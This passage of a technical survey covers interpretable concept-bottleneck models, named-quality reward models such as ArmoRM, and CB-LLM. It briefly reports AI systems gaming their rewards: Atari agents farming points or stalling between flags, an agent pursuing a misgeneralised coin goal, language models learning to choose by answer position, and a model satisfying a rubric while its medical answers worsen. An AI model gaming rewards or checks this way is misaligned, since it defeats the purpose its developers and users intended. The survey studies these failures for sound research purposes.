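Independent training leaves the scores graded, but f never learns to use extra information encoded in them. Some leakage remains, since on six of the ten knee concepts the independent model's error was slightly below that of the true concept, perhaps because a value between two grades carries more information than either grade. Independent training also prevents f from adapting to g's mistakes. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) gives this lack of communication as the reason accuracy falls when independent training is combined with yes-or-no concepts.

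When the list of concepts is incomplete, rounding and independent training both leave the model without information it needs. Havasi and colleagues added a declared side channel, a separate set of unnamed yes-or-no units (100 for birds, 20 for the hospital data) that f takes as input alongside the named ones. They also trained a small network to predict the unnamed units from the named concepts. A user can in effect switch the side channel off by replacing its real values with these predictions, because it then adds nothing from the image. The model matched the accuracy of the leaky joint model with the channel on, and performed about as well as a model that never had a side channel with it off.

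The switch makes it possible to measure how much the named concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

which divides the information that the concepts c give about the answer by the information that the concepts and the input x give together. If the concepts supply 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, C is 0.75 and a quarter of the relevant information has no name.

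*Eliminating Information Leakage* argues that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to correct concepts. Interpretability is lost for whatever passes through the unnamed units, but the ability to correct concepts doesn't have to be. In the hospital task, corrections worked exactly as well with the side channel as in a model trained on every concept, and in the bird task they worked less well only for the first one or two groups of attributes. Earlier models with unnamed units had barely responded to corrections, so the result depends on how the channel is built and trained. Steerling-8B, a language model with tens of thousands of named concepts, also has unnamed channels.

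Other designs try to limit what the named units can carry. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for any information in a unit that is not relevant to its concept. Kalampalikis and colleagues report that letting a designer choose which concepts may influence which answers also reduces leakage, since "has wings" can no longer affect answers unrelated to wings. However, a graded score on a permitted connection could still encode information beyond its concept.

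### Right answers from wrong meanings

A concept unit can also have the wrong meaning altogether. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model with the units "pedestrian" and "red light" and a fixed rule that the car must stop if either is on. The training data labels only whether the car should stop or go. The model could turn on "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights and still make every decision correctly. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a model reaches the right answers through concepts that don't match their names. Rounding the scores doesn't help, because they may already be clear yes-or-no values for the wrong concepts.

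The scene can be an empty road, a pedestrian, a red light, or both a pedestrian and a red light. Correct decisions require both units to be off for the empty road and at least one to be on for each of the other three scenes, which can happen in three ways per scene. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning unit values to scenes give perfect decisions, but only one of them matches the units' names.

The difference matters once the rule changes. If the car may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, a model that registers pedestrians only as red lights would not stop for them. If the training data also included the correct emergency decision for each scene, the 27 assignments would shrink to four. The "pedestrian" unit would have to be correct in every scene, and the "red light" unit could be wrong only in scenes that contain a pedestrian. Labelling the red lights in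 those scenes would leave only the intended assignment. The meanings would then be identifiable, that is, the data would fit no others.

Marconato and colleagues list four factors that determine whether a network learns a shortcut: the rules connecting concepts to answers, the situations the training data covers, the kinds of function the network can learn, and the loss. Accuracy on the answers is not among them, and a test set drawn from the same situations as the training data can't reveal a shortcut.

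A concept bottleneck usually has to learn f as well, which gives it more room for error. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, give the example of a model that sees two handwritten digits and says whether their sum is odd. The training pairs include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answer for every training pair, 0 when both digits are even or both are odd and 1 when an odd digit comes before an even one. An even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which is wrong.

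Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if each unit matches exactly one true concept and f gives the right answer for every combination of concept values, including those missing from the training data. The units may come in a different order or use different values, such as 1 for "absent", as long as f undoes the change. The researchers then derive a formula for the number of shortcuts in a task, which is the number of pairs of g and f that fit all the training answers minus the number of pairs with the intended semantics. They assume that the input reveals the true concepts and that these concepts determine the answer. If there are no shortcuts and some further conditions hold, a model that fits the training data perfectly must have learned the intended semantics.

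In practice the count is often very large, and Bortolotti and colleagues found that remedies that work when the rule is fixed often fail when the model has to learn it. The direct remedy is to label the concepts. The 2020 bottlenecks were trained with concept labels on every example, so they were much less exposed to shortcuts than models trained on answers alone. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to prevent shortcuts without a large labelling effort, which the later label-free designs were meant to avoid.

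### Random words as concepts

In the label-free designs, the concept layer can fail to restrict what the final layer computes at all. Suppose an image is described by two numbers, u and v, and two concept units output a = 2u + v and b = u + v. The final layer can recover both numbers, since a − b = u and 2b − a = v, and can then compute anything that a linear layer could have computed from the image, whatever the two units are named. This is why random strings of letters worked as concepts in the linear bottlenecks that Tapli and colleagues examined in March 2026, and why a list of terms from Roman law worked equally well for classifying photographs of everyday things.

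The nonlinear step they insert only partly prevents this. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Since the model reached 85.5% with relevant concepts, it must still have classified about 60% of the photographs correctly with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing. This is the same effect as with the random planes in 2021, but in modern image models.

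Training the final layer to imitate an unrestricted classifier raised the model's score from 82.3% to that 85.5%. The classifier itself reached 91.3%. The gap was wider on photographs of places, where the bottleneck reached 35.4% and the classifier 47.3%. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether the imitation increases leakage. The concept units are already fixed when the imitation training begins, but the digit experiment showed that f can find unintended information even in units trained without knowledge of the task.

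Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to screen a list of concepts before training. They take the 100 concepts that score highest on an image, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and can't exceed 4.61. Relevant concepts averaged 3.66 on ImageNet, and random strings averaged 4.57. The difference was much smaller on birds, with 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.55 for random strings. The measure can flag a useless list, but it can't show that a trained model uses a good list as intended.

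### When the concepts leave something out

No remedy can remove leakage and keep all the accuracy if the concepts are incomplete. A model that uses only the named concepts can't do better than the best predictor given their true values, so any accuracy beyond that must come from unnamed information. When the concepts are complete, the trade-off can nearly disappear. Havasi and colleagues' sequential model came within a point of the best leaky model on birds and did slightly better than it on the hospital data, though it took longer to train.

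Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concepts are normally incomplete outside the laboratory, so designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the answer when every named concept is set to its true value, so f has to use the true concepts and the unnamed information together.

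He tested the idea on bird identification, using only 22 of the attributes. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed units and the new loss term identified 73.3%, predicted the named attributes about as well, and improved when a person corrected those predictions. Without the new term, a model with 500 unnamed units hardly responded to corrections.

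Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the leaky model used the concepts in the same way as the clean one. For each species, he compared the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two clean models trained from different random starting points. This is good evidence that the named concepts kept their roles, but much weaker evidence about the 500 unnamed units, which together account for most of a 26-point gain in accuracy even though their individual weights may be small.

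Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a clean model with incomplete concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. This is persuasive for someone who wants the most accurate classifier that still accepts corrections, but less so for someone who wants to rule out that a prediction depends on something unnamed. The clean model identifies fewer birds, but it uses only named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't dispute that leaked information may include accidental patterns that fail when the data changes, but he sets that concern aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

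## Game agents and reward models that decide through named qualities

The bird and knee models only classify images, so nothing in them could count as a value. Game-playing agents come closer to having values because they act to bring about outcomes. Reward models score a language model's answers during training and so influence what it learns to do. Researchers have built both kinds of system around named concepts.

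### From objects to actions

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for nine Atari video games that reach each decision in readable steps:

- An object detector lists the objects on the screen with properties such as type, position, previous position and size.
- Fixed formulas turn these properties into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
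- A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose an action from the relations.
- After training, the researchers convert this network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

In a skiing game, for example, one decision tree steers right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Training doesn't change the formula for a relation like this, so it can't come to encode hidden information as a learned "has wings" score can.

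The experiments avoided most of the problem of vision by reading the objects from the game's memory. When the researchers hid 5% of the objects and blurred the positions of the rest, a neural-network version of the agents did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. A list of objects isn't enough for some games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent also has to know the layout of the maze.

On most of the nine games, the concept agents roughly matched or beat ordinary agents that learned from pixels. In Boxing, however, the agent whose concepts a person had pruned scored 69, while the ordinary agent scored 90.

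### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. One agent's decision tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, even though the sensible strategy is to follow it. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and that paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

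To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the concept agents and the ordinary agents fell to about the level of random play. The ordinary agents evidently had the same flaw, but saliency maps, the usual method of inspecting them, had not revealed it. The maps had marked both paddles and the ball, as expected for an agent that plays properly.

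Removing the opponent from the list of objects corrected this, because a newly trained agent then couldn't use it. That agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

| Player | Score in ordinary Pong |
|---|---|
| Concept agent that could use the opponent's position | 17.2 |
| Concept agent with the opponent removed | 17.5 |
| Ordinary agent | 16.4 |
| Human | 14.6 |
| Random play | −20.7 |

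The differences between the three trained agents are no larger than the variation within each, so ordinary scores would not have shown which agent was following the ball.

This looks more like a mistake about evidence than goal misalignment, as Delfosse and colleagues describe it, because the agent didn't skilfully pursue a different goal when the opponent was hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a clearer example of a wrong goal. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

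Delfosse and colleagues had to change the reward to change what their agents aimed at. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents learned to stay there and punch until the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey. In the skiing game, they added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. It skied on only after they added another reward for speed. The concepts made these rewards easy to write, but the skiing example shows that a reward built from clear concepts can still teach the wrong behaviour.

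### Nineteen ratings and a weight for each

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. In the usual design, the reward model gives answers A and B one score each, r_A and r_B, and predicts that people will prefer A with probability

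1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the reward model has learned to favour long answers, the language model will learn to pad its answers, and a single score does not show why.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the score into 19 ratings. Its model, ArmoRM, starts from a version of the language model Llama-3 8B that had already been trained as a one-score reward model. The researchers froze this model and fitted a linear layer that predicts the ratings from its final hidden state. The ratings come from eight datasets and include correctness, honesty, safety, verbosity and code readability. Four of them are only general scores for quality. Helpfulness appears twice because human raters used one definition in one dataset and GPT-4 used another elsewhere.

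A second network, called the gate, reads only the prompt x and outputs a weight w for each rating. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The score for an answer y is

R(x, y) = w₁(x) r₁′(x, y) + … + w₁₉(x) r₁₉′(x, y),

where r′ is a rating after a correction for length. The gate learns its weights from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain, and only helpfulness and safety have any weight. One answer gives a fast method that mixes two cleaning products, and gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Another gives a slow but safe method, and gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the gate sets the weights at 0.8 and 0.2, the fast method scores 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 and the safe one 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58. An engineer who looks at these numbers can see that safety counted for too little. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the safe answer wins by 0.78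 to 0.48.

The correction for length is necessary because most of the ratings rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others,

r′ = r − λ r_verbosity,

and choose λ so that the corrected rating has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. With λ at 0.5, a wordy answer rated 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for verbosity falls to 0.5. A concise one rated 0.8 and 0.2 falls only to 0.7. This removes the overall trend in the reference data, but as with the attempts to stop leakage by removing correlations, the two quantities can still depend on each other.

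Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Model | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion weights | 89.0 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| One-score reward model, 8 billion weights | 83.6 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
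| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Nemotron-4 reward model, 340 billion weights | 89.3 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

ArmoRM easily beat the one-score model it was built from, so the named ratings didn't ruin its accuracy. They may not have caused the improvement, though. The researchers trained the gate on ten sets of answer pairs but didn't train a one-score model on the same data for comparison.

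ArmoRM uses named qualities only in its last steps. Linear probes on a frozen network produce the ratings, which serve as a bottleneck much like post-hoc concept bottlenecks for images.

### Choosing which labels to buy

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues object that ArmoRM repeats some concepts, has ratings for only part of its data and was never tested to see whether each rating measures its concept. Their own reward model uses ten concepts, including honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o supplied the labels by picking the better of two answers on each concept.

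Collecting ten labels for every pair of answers is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues looked for a way to choose the most useful ones. With their best rule, expected information gain, they choose labels on which plausible versions of the model disagree. Suppose half the versions give a 90% chance that the first answer is the more honest one, and the other half give 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The expected gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. If every version gave 50%, the gain would be zero, because the label couldn't show which version was right.

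This rule improved the accuracy of the concepts faster than choosing labels at random, and accuracy on the final preferences stayed about the same. The researchers had computed those preferences as a weighted sum of the concept labels, so the ten concepts were certain to contain everything needed to predict them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same concepts would be enough to predict what people actually prefer.

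### Named rewards in 2026

ArmoRM is still widely used. In July 2026 it was one of the two most downloaded dedicated reward models among the 27 models compared in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026). Of the five models they studied closely, ArmoRM came fourth at preferring safe answers to unsafe ones, with 84.8% correct, while Skywork, a one-score model of the same size, got 92.2%. Having a rating called "safety" evidently doesn't make a reward model especially good at judging safety.

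Some evidence suggests that ArmoRM uses different parts of its network for different qualities. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) listed the ten components that contributed most to the score for each of several kinds of answer pairs, such as those testing helpfulness or safety. The lists overlapped much less in ArmoRM than in Skywork (about 0.5 against 0.88, where 1 means identical lists). But a component's apparent contribution didn't predict the effect of altering it. The alteration test used only three answer pairs for ArmoRM, so neither result is strong evidence of where a quality is located.

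Newer reward models also have separate outputs for named qualities. To score research questions, *IntelliAsk* (2026) adds an output for each quality to a frozen language model with 20 billion weights. *Pragma-VL* (2026) scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately and uses the result to train a model that handles images and text. In its comparison, training with a single-output reward model pushed performance far below where it had started. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead looks for meaningful features in the network's activations, so nobody has to label qualities in advance.

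Another approach is to write the qualities in ordinary language. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the subject of *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a judge model checks each answer against a list of written criteria. Software then combines the results, usually as a weighted sum.

In such a sum, trivial merits can make up for a serious omission. Suppose a medical rubric gives five points for telling a patient to go to hospital and one point for each of six pieces of general advice. An answer that gives all the advice but doesn't mention the hospital gets six points, one more than an answer that only sends the patient there. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in training. The model learned to meet more of the rubric's criteria, but its answers became less appropriate when judged on separate criteria from physicians.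 Grouping the rubric's criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. ArmoRM's score is also a weighted sum, which is why the dangerous drain answer could win.

### Why a named reward doesn't place a value

A reward model with named qualities makes it clearer what developers are rewarding. It doesn't determine where the language model stores what it learns from those rewards. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each answer changes the language model's weights θ by

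Δθ = η R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x),

where η is the step size and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction that makes the answer more probable, and R sets how far to move. If ArmoRM gives the dangerous drain answer 0.78, the change is exactly the same as if a reward model with no named parts had given it 0.78. Practical methods usually rescale R first, but they too pass on a single number. The names help the people who design and check the reward, and no trace of them reaches the language model.

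Even when every reward is correct, the rewards don't fully determine what a model learns. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to choose by position.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the related argument that reward changes an agent's network during training, but the trained agent need not pursue reward itself. An agent rewarded for eating pizza might learn to seek pizza and turn down reward that comes without it. Turner limits this argument to methods like the one in the formula. The writer Gwern replied that many other algorithms do optimise reward, which prompted the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*. They disagree about what trained agents pursue,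 but on either view no one knows where in the network that goal is located.

Tests of models trained with named rewards typically measure only outputs. For example, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used ArmoRM's ratings both to train a language model with one billion weights and to evaluate its answers. Such ratings can show that the answers changed, but not what changed inside the model.

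### Putting the named rewards inside the agent

The best reply to this argument is that the agent itself can decide through named rewards. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built such an agent for a simple strategy game where it must attack one of four objects at each step. It receives six types of reward, such as points for damaging enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. For each type c, a separate network estimates Q_c(s, a), the future reward of that type if the agent takes action a in situation s. The agent adds the six estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

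Suppose that attacking a large fort has estimates of +120 for enemy damage and −50 for friendly damage, while attacking a small one has +80 and −20. The totals are 70 and 60, so the agent attacks the large fort. If an engineer doubled the weight of friendly damage, the totals would be 20 and 40, and the agent would attack the small one. Anderson and colleagues didn't try such a change, but the design guarantees this result. The named variables stand for outcomes and determine which ones the agent acts to bring about, so this agent is much closer to having placed values than the Pong agent is.

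The names also helped people find a flaw. Anderson and colleagues showed the agent to 124 people with no training in AI, and those who could see the six estimates as bars understood it better. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for friendly damage even when it was attacking enemies. It did so because its training method counted its random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly forts.

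A named estimate can still have the wrong meaning. If an agent has a network for "coin" and every coin in training lies at the end of the level, that network could learn to recognise the end of the level instead. The estimates also depend on the agent behaving as it did in training, so they become less accurate once someone changes the weights. The strategy game provides an exact value for each type of reward, but no program can measure exactly how honest an answer is.

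Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, gave a language model something similar. They keep each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and train a small addition to it,

W = W₀ + UΣVᵀ,

where Σ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. Most methods would let training choose all of these entries. Panacea reserves some of them, in every layer, for the weights that a person gives to named preferences such as helpfulness and harmlessness. At each training step, the procedure draws these weights at random, inserts them into the model and uses the same weights to combine the training objectives. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for instance, helpfulness counts for 70% of the objective on that step. A user can later enter different weights and change the model's behaviour without retraining it. Zhong and colleagues tested up to ten preferences at once and got better trade-offs than by averaging separately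 trained models.

This gives the strength of a named preference a fixed place in a language model. But the model's learned notion of helpfulness is spread through U, V and the original weights, which have no named parts. If the model learned that long answers are helpful, raising the weight on helpfulness would make its answers longer. Gradient routing is instead meant to control where in the network learning takes place. Cloud and colleagues used it to train a grid-world agent with two goals in separate parts of its network.

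## CB-LLM: adding a concept layer to an existing language model

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a layer of named units to existing language models. Their design, CB-LLM, has one version that classifies text and another that generates it. In the classifier, every prediction passes through the named units, much as in the label-free bottlenecks for images. The generator can't rely on the named units alone, because predicting the next word takes far more information than a short list of concepts contains.

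### From a list of phrases to a classifier

The researchers asked ChatGPT to list typical features of each class. For negative Yelp reviews, the list included "overpriced" and "unappetizing food". A sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, then scored how similar each text was to each phrase. Scoring the largest datasets, with 560,000 texts each, took about 1.6 hours. Asking a language model about each pair of text and phrase would have required up to 267 million queries.

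Similarity scores are often wrong, so Sun and colleagues correct them automatically using the true class of each text. They set a score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT proposed the phrase for a class other than the text's own. For example, a favourable review that calls the lobster pricey but superb might score 0.4 for "overpriced" and 0.6 for "amazing flavours". ChatGPT proposed "overpriced" for negative reviews, so its score becomes 0, while the score for "amazing flavours" stays at 0.6.

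The researchers then train the concept layer and the language model beneath it together to match the corrected scores. Finally, they set negative activations to zero and fit a linear output layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero so that each class depends on fewer concepts. The table compares the resulting model with the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned (trained further) on the same task without concepts.

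| Dataset | Classes | Named concepts | CB-LLM, uncorrected scores | CB-LLM, corrected scores | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News (AG News) | 4 | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction closes nearly all of the accuracy gap, but it also changes what the units mean. In the lobster example, the "overpriced" unit learns to stay at zero even though the review complains about the price. It learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". This is a form of leakage, caused here by the training labels themselves.

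Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, retrained CB-LLM on the news data and measured how closely its concepts aligned with single classes. CB-LLM scored 0.82, while their own design, which learns its concepts without a list for each class, scored 0.51. Some of CB-LLM's alignment is expected because ChatGPT wrote each concept phrase for one class, but the correction probably adds to it.

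Sun and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the texts that most activated a unit matched its name. The average was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a system trained on a language model's labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. Because the test covers only the strongest activations, it can't reveal when a unit fails to activate but should, as in the lobster review. Even some of the strongest activations are doubtful, since two of the top five texts for "great chemistry between actors" praise a single performer.

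Deleting a unit had roughly the intended effect. When the researchers removed the "overpriced" unit, the model's prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews clearly implied that something was overpriced.

### Why the writing version needs unnamed units

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories with 623 named concepts. A model that predicted from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. Adding an unrestricted set of unnamed units closed most of that gap, but it reduced the effect of changing a concept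 by hand to about a third of what it had been.

The text-generating version of CB-LLM starts from the language model Llama 3 8B. The model's final hidden state feeds two parallel layers, one of named units and one of unnamed units. The output layer takes both as input and computes a score for every token. During training, the named units learn to identify the text's concept label while the full model learns to predict the next token.

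Nothing so far makes the output layer use the named units. Suppose a unit called "positive review" outputs 5 in positive reviews and 0 in negative ones, and an unnamed unit has learned to do the same. Giving either unit a weight of 1 adds 5 to the score of "delicious" in positive reviews and nothing in negative ones, so both choices predict the training text equally well. But if the weight is on the unnamed unit, setting the named unit to 100 doesn't change the score of "delicious". Training slightly favours this outcome, because CB-LLM penalises large weights on the named units but not on the unnamed ones.

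Sun and colleagues' remedy is adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn opposing tasks. A linear classifier learns to identify the concept from the unnamed units alone. At the same time, the unnamed layer learns to make the classifier's probabilities as even as possible, by minimising

Σ p log p,

where p is the probability given to each concept. With two concepts, this sum is −0.33 when the classifier is 90% sure of one of them and −0.69, its lowest possible value, when it gives each 50%. Whatever trace of the concept the classifier finds, the unnamed layer learns to remove. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

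The method covers only traces of the listed concepts that a linear classifier can detect. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose leaving related information in the unnamed part and updating that part whenever a person changes a concept. Their design learns how named and unnamed variables vary together. For example, if an unnamed variable typically rises by 0.5 when a concept rises by 1, then a person who raises the concept by 2 also raises the unnamed variable by 1. They did not develop this design for language models, where the unnamed part is much larger.

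### Detection, steering and fluency

The text-generation experiments used far fewer concepts than the classifiers. Sun and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset and used the dataset's classes as its concepts, so the four models had 2, 2, 4 and 14 named units. Each unit stands for a whole class, such as "sports news" or "negative review", rather than something as specific as "overpriced". The automatic scoring method could supply finer concepts, but the reported experiments didn't use it for generation.

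To test steering, the researchers set one named unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They measured fluency as the perplexity of the text under an ordinary Llama 3 8B, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Concept detected | Steering succeeded | Steering without adversarial training | Perplexity, CB-LLM | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 |
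|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 98.6% | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 94.4% | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.2% | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The named units detected concepts almost as well as a Llama 3 model fine-tuned only to classify. Without adversarial training, steering succeeded about as often as chance on film reviews, where chance is 50%. It beat chance on news (25%) and encyclopedia entries (7%), so the named units still had some influence there, although Sun and colleagues describe steering without this training as close to random. Adversarial training raised success by 25 to 55 percentage points.

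Fluency fell on three of the four datasets, and perplexity on Yelp reviews doubled. Sun and colleagues consider such differences minor because text that isn't fluent can reach a perplexity of about 500. The results also depend on the underlying model. With Mistral 7B in place of Llama 3, steering between news topics succeeded only 62% of the time.

Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, extended the design to control four attributes of a review at once, such as its sentiment and the type of cuisine, and represented each attribute with 32 numbers instead of one. An obvious way to choose those numbers before the model writes is to adjust them until the bottleneck's own classifiers predict the desired attributes. The classifiers did predict them, but the generated reviews had the right attributes only 41 to 47% of the time, against 42.5% for chance, and often degenerated into repetition.

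The chosen numbers were three to seven times farther from those seen in training than numbers that worked. When Bing and Shao instead used a small network to estimate the average numbers for texts with the desired attributes, accuracy rose to between 55 and 76%, even though the tested combination of attributes was absent from training. CB-LLM evidently tolerates a setting of 100, but a concept layer's reading doesn't show that the text will match it.

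### A chatbot with four named units

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B into a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether the user's question is benign or harmful, and the other two control whether the answer is benign or toxic. The detecting units were right on 99.96% of the test set. In one example, the "harmful" unit responded strongly to the words "kill" and "people". Steering the answer succeeded 91% of the time.

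Detection doesn't suppress anything by itself, since a person or a separate program still has to set the units that control the answer. Anyone with access to those units can also turn the toxic one up. The units switch between two kinds of answer, and the experiment gives no evidence that the chatbot has come to value harmlessness.

### Proteins, where a formula can supply the label

Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar design to proteins in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a language model can learn to fill in missing letters as it would missing words. They trained models with between 24 million and 3 billion weights, including a concept layer from the start. Changing a concept's value altered the corresponding property of the generated proteins about three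 times as much as the comparison methods did. The models predicted missing letters about as well as ordinary protein models. The connection from concepts to letters is linear, so a biologist can read off which amino acids each concept makes more likely.

Protein designers can calculate many of the properties they care about from a protein's string of letters. Hydropathy, for example, measures how strongly a protein repels water, and a standard way to calculate it is to average published values for the amino acids in the chain. A fragment made of isoleucine (4.5), alanine (1.8) and lysine (−3.9) has a hydropathy of 2.4/3 = 0.8. Everyone who applies the formula gets the same label, and labeling millions of proteins takes almost no computation. Researchers can also use the formula to check whether steering worked.

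No formula can determine whether a review calls a restaurant overpriced. CB-LLM needed a chatbot to propose that concept, an embedding model to score it and the answer itself to correct the score. The steering test also relied on another model to judge the results. For proteins, a formula can compute a property of the sequence, but laboratory tests are still needed to find out whether the protein works as a drug.

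### What changes beneath the layer

CB-LLM's training updates the language model beneath the concept layer but doesn't assign any concept to a fixed place there. Every term in the loss applies to the named units, the unnamed units or the final prediction, so training can reduce the loss while leaving the internal arrangement of the layers below as it was.

Adversarial training also does not remove a concept from the layers below the concept layer. The named and unnamed units read the same hidden state, so a unit that detects harmful questions can work only if that state contains the information. The training only stops the unnamed units from passing that information on in a form the classifier can read. Steering also acts above these layers. Turning up the benign-answer unit changes the probabilities of the next token, and it affects the layers below only when they process the resulting tokens.

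A concept layer can perform well without any change to the network beneath it. Ranjbar and colleagues attached small concept layers at several depths of a network and made the prediction depend only on them, while the hidden states still passed directly from each layer to the next. On the news data, this reached 95.1% accuracy with a frozen network that had already been fine-tuned for the task, compared with 94.4% when everything was trained together and 94.8% for ordinary RoBERTa. In the frozen version, removing the ten most influential concept units lowered the predicted class's probability by about 0.43 more than removing ten at random, so the predictions did depend on the concept units.

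Predicting words was harder. When a version built on the language model Qwen had to fill in a missing verb, the right word was among its top ten guesses 80.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% without the concept layers.

When fine-tuning changes the layers beneath the concept layer, the change can be hard to see. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after four kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, such as training on maths problems. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, stayed above 0.96. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list. The similarity of those features fell as low as 0.56, with the sharpest drops in the deeper layers. None of the four tasks involved a concept layer,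 but the result makes it risky to assume that a model still works the same way internally after one is added.

In the later paper *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) criticise CB-LLM for being tied to one task and to the last layer. They instead convert the hidden state into concept scores partway through a trained model, then convert those scores back into a hidden state that the layers above must use. The layers below are as opaque as before.

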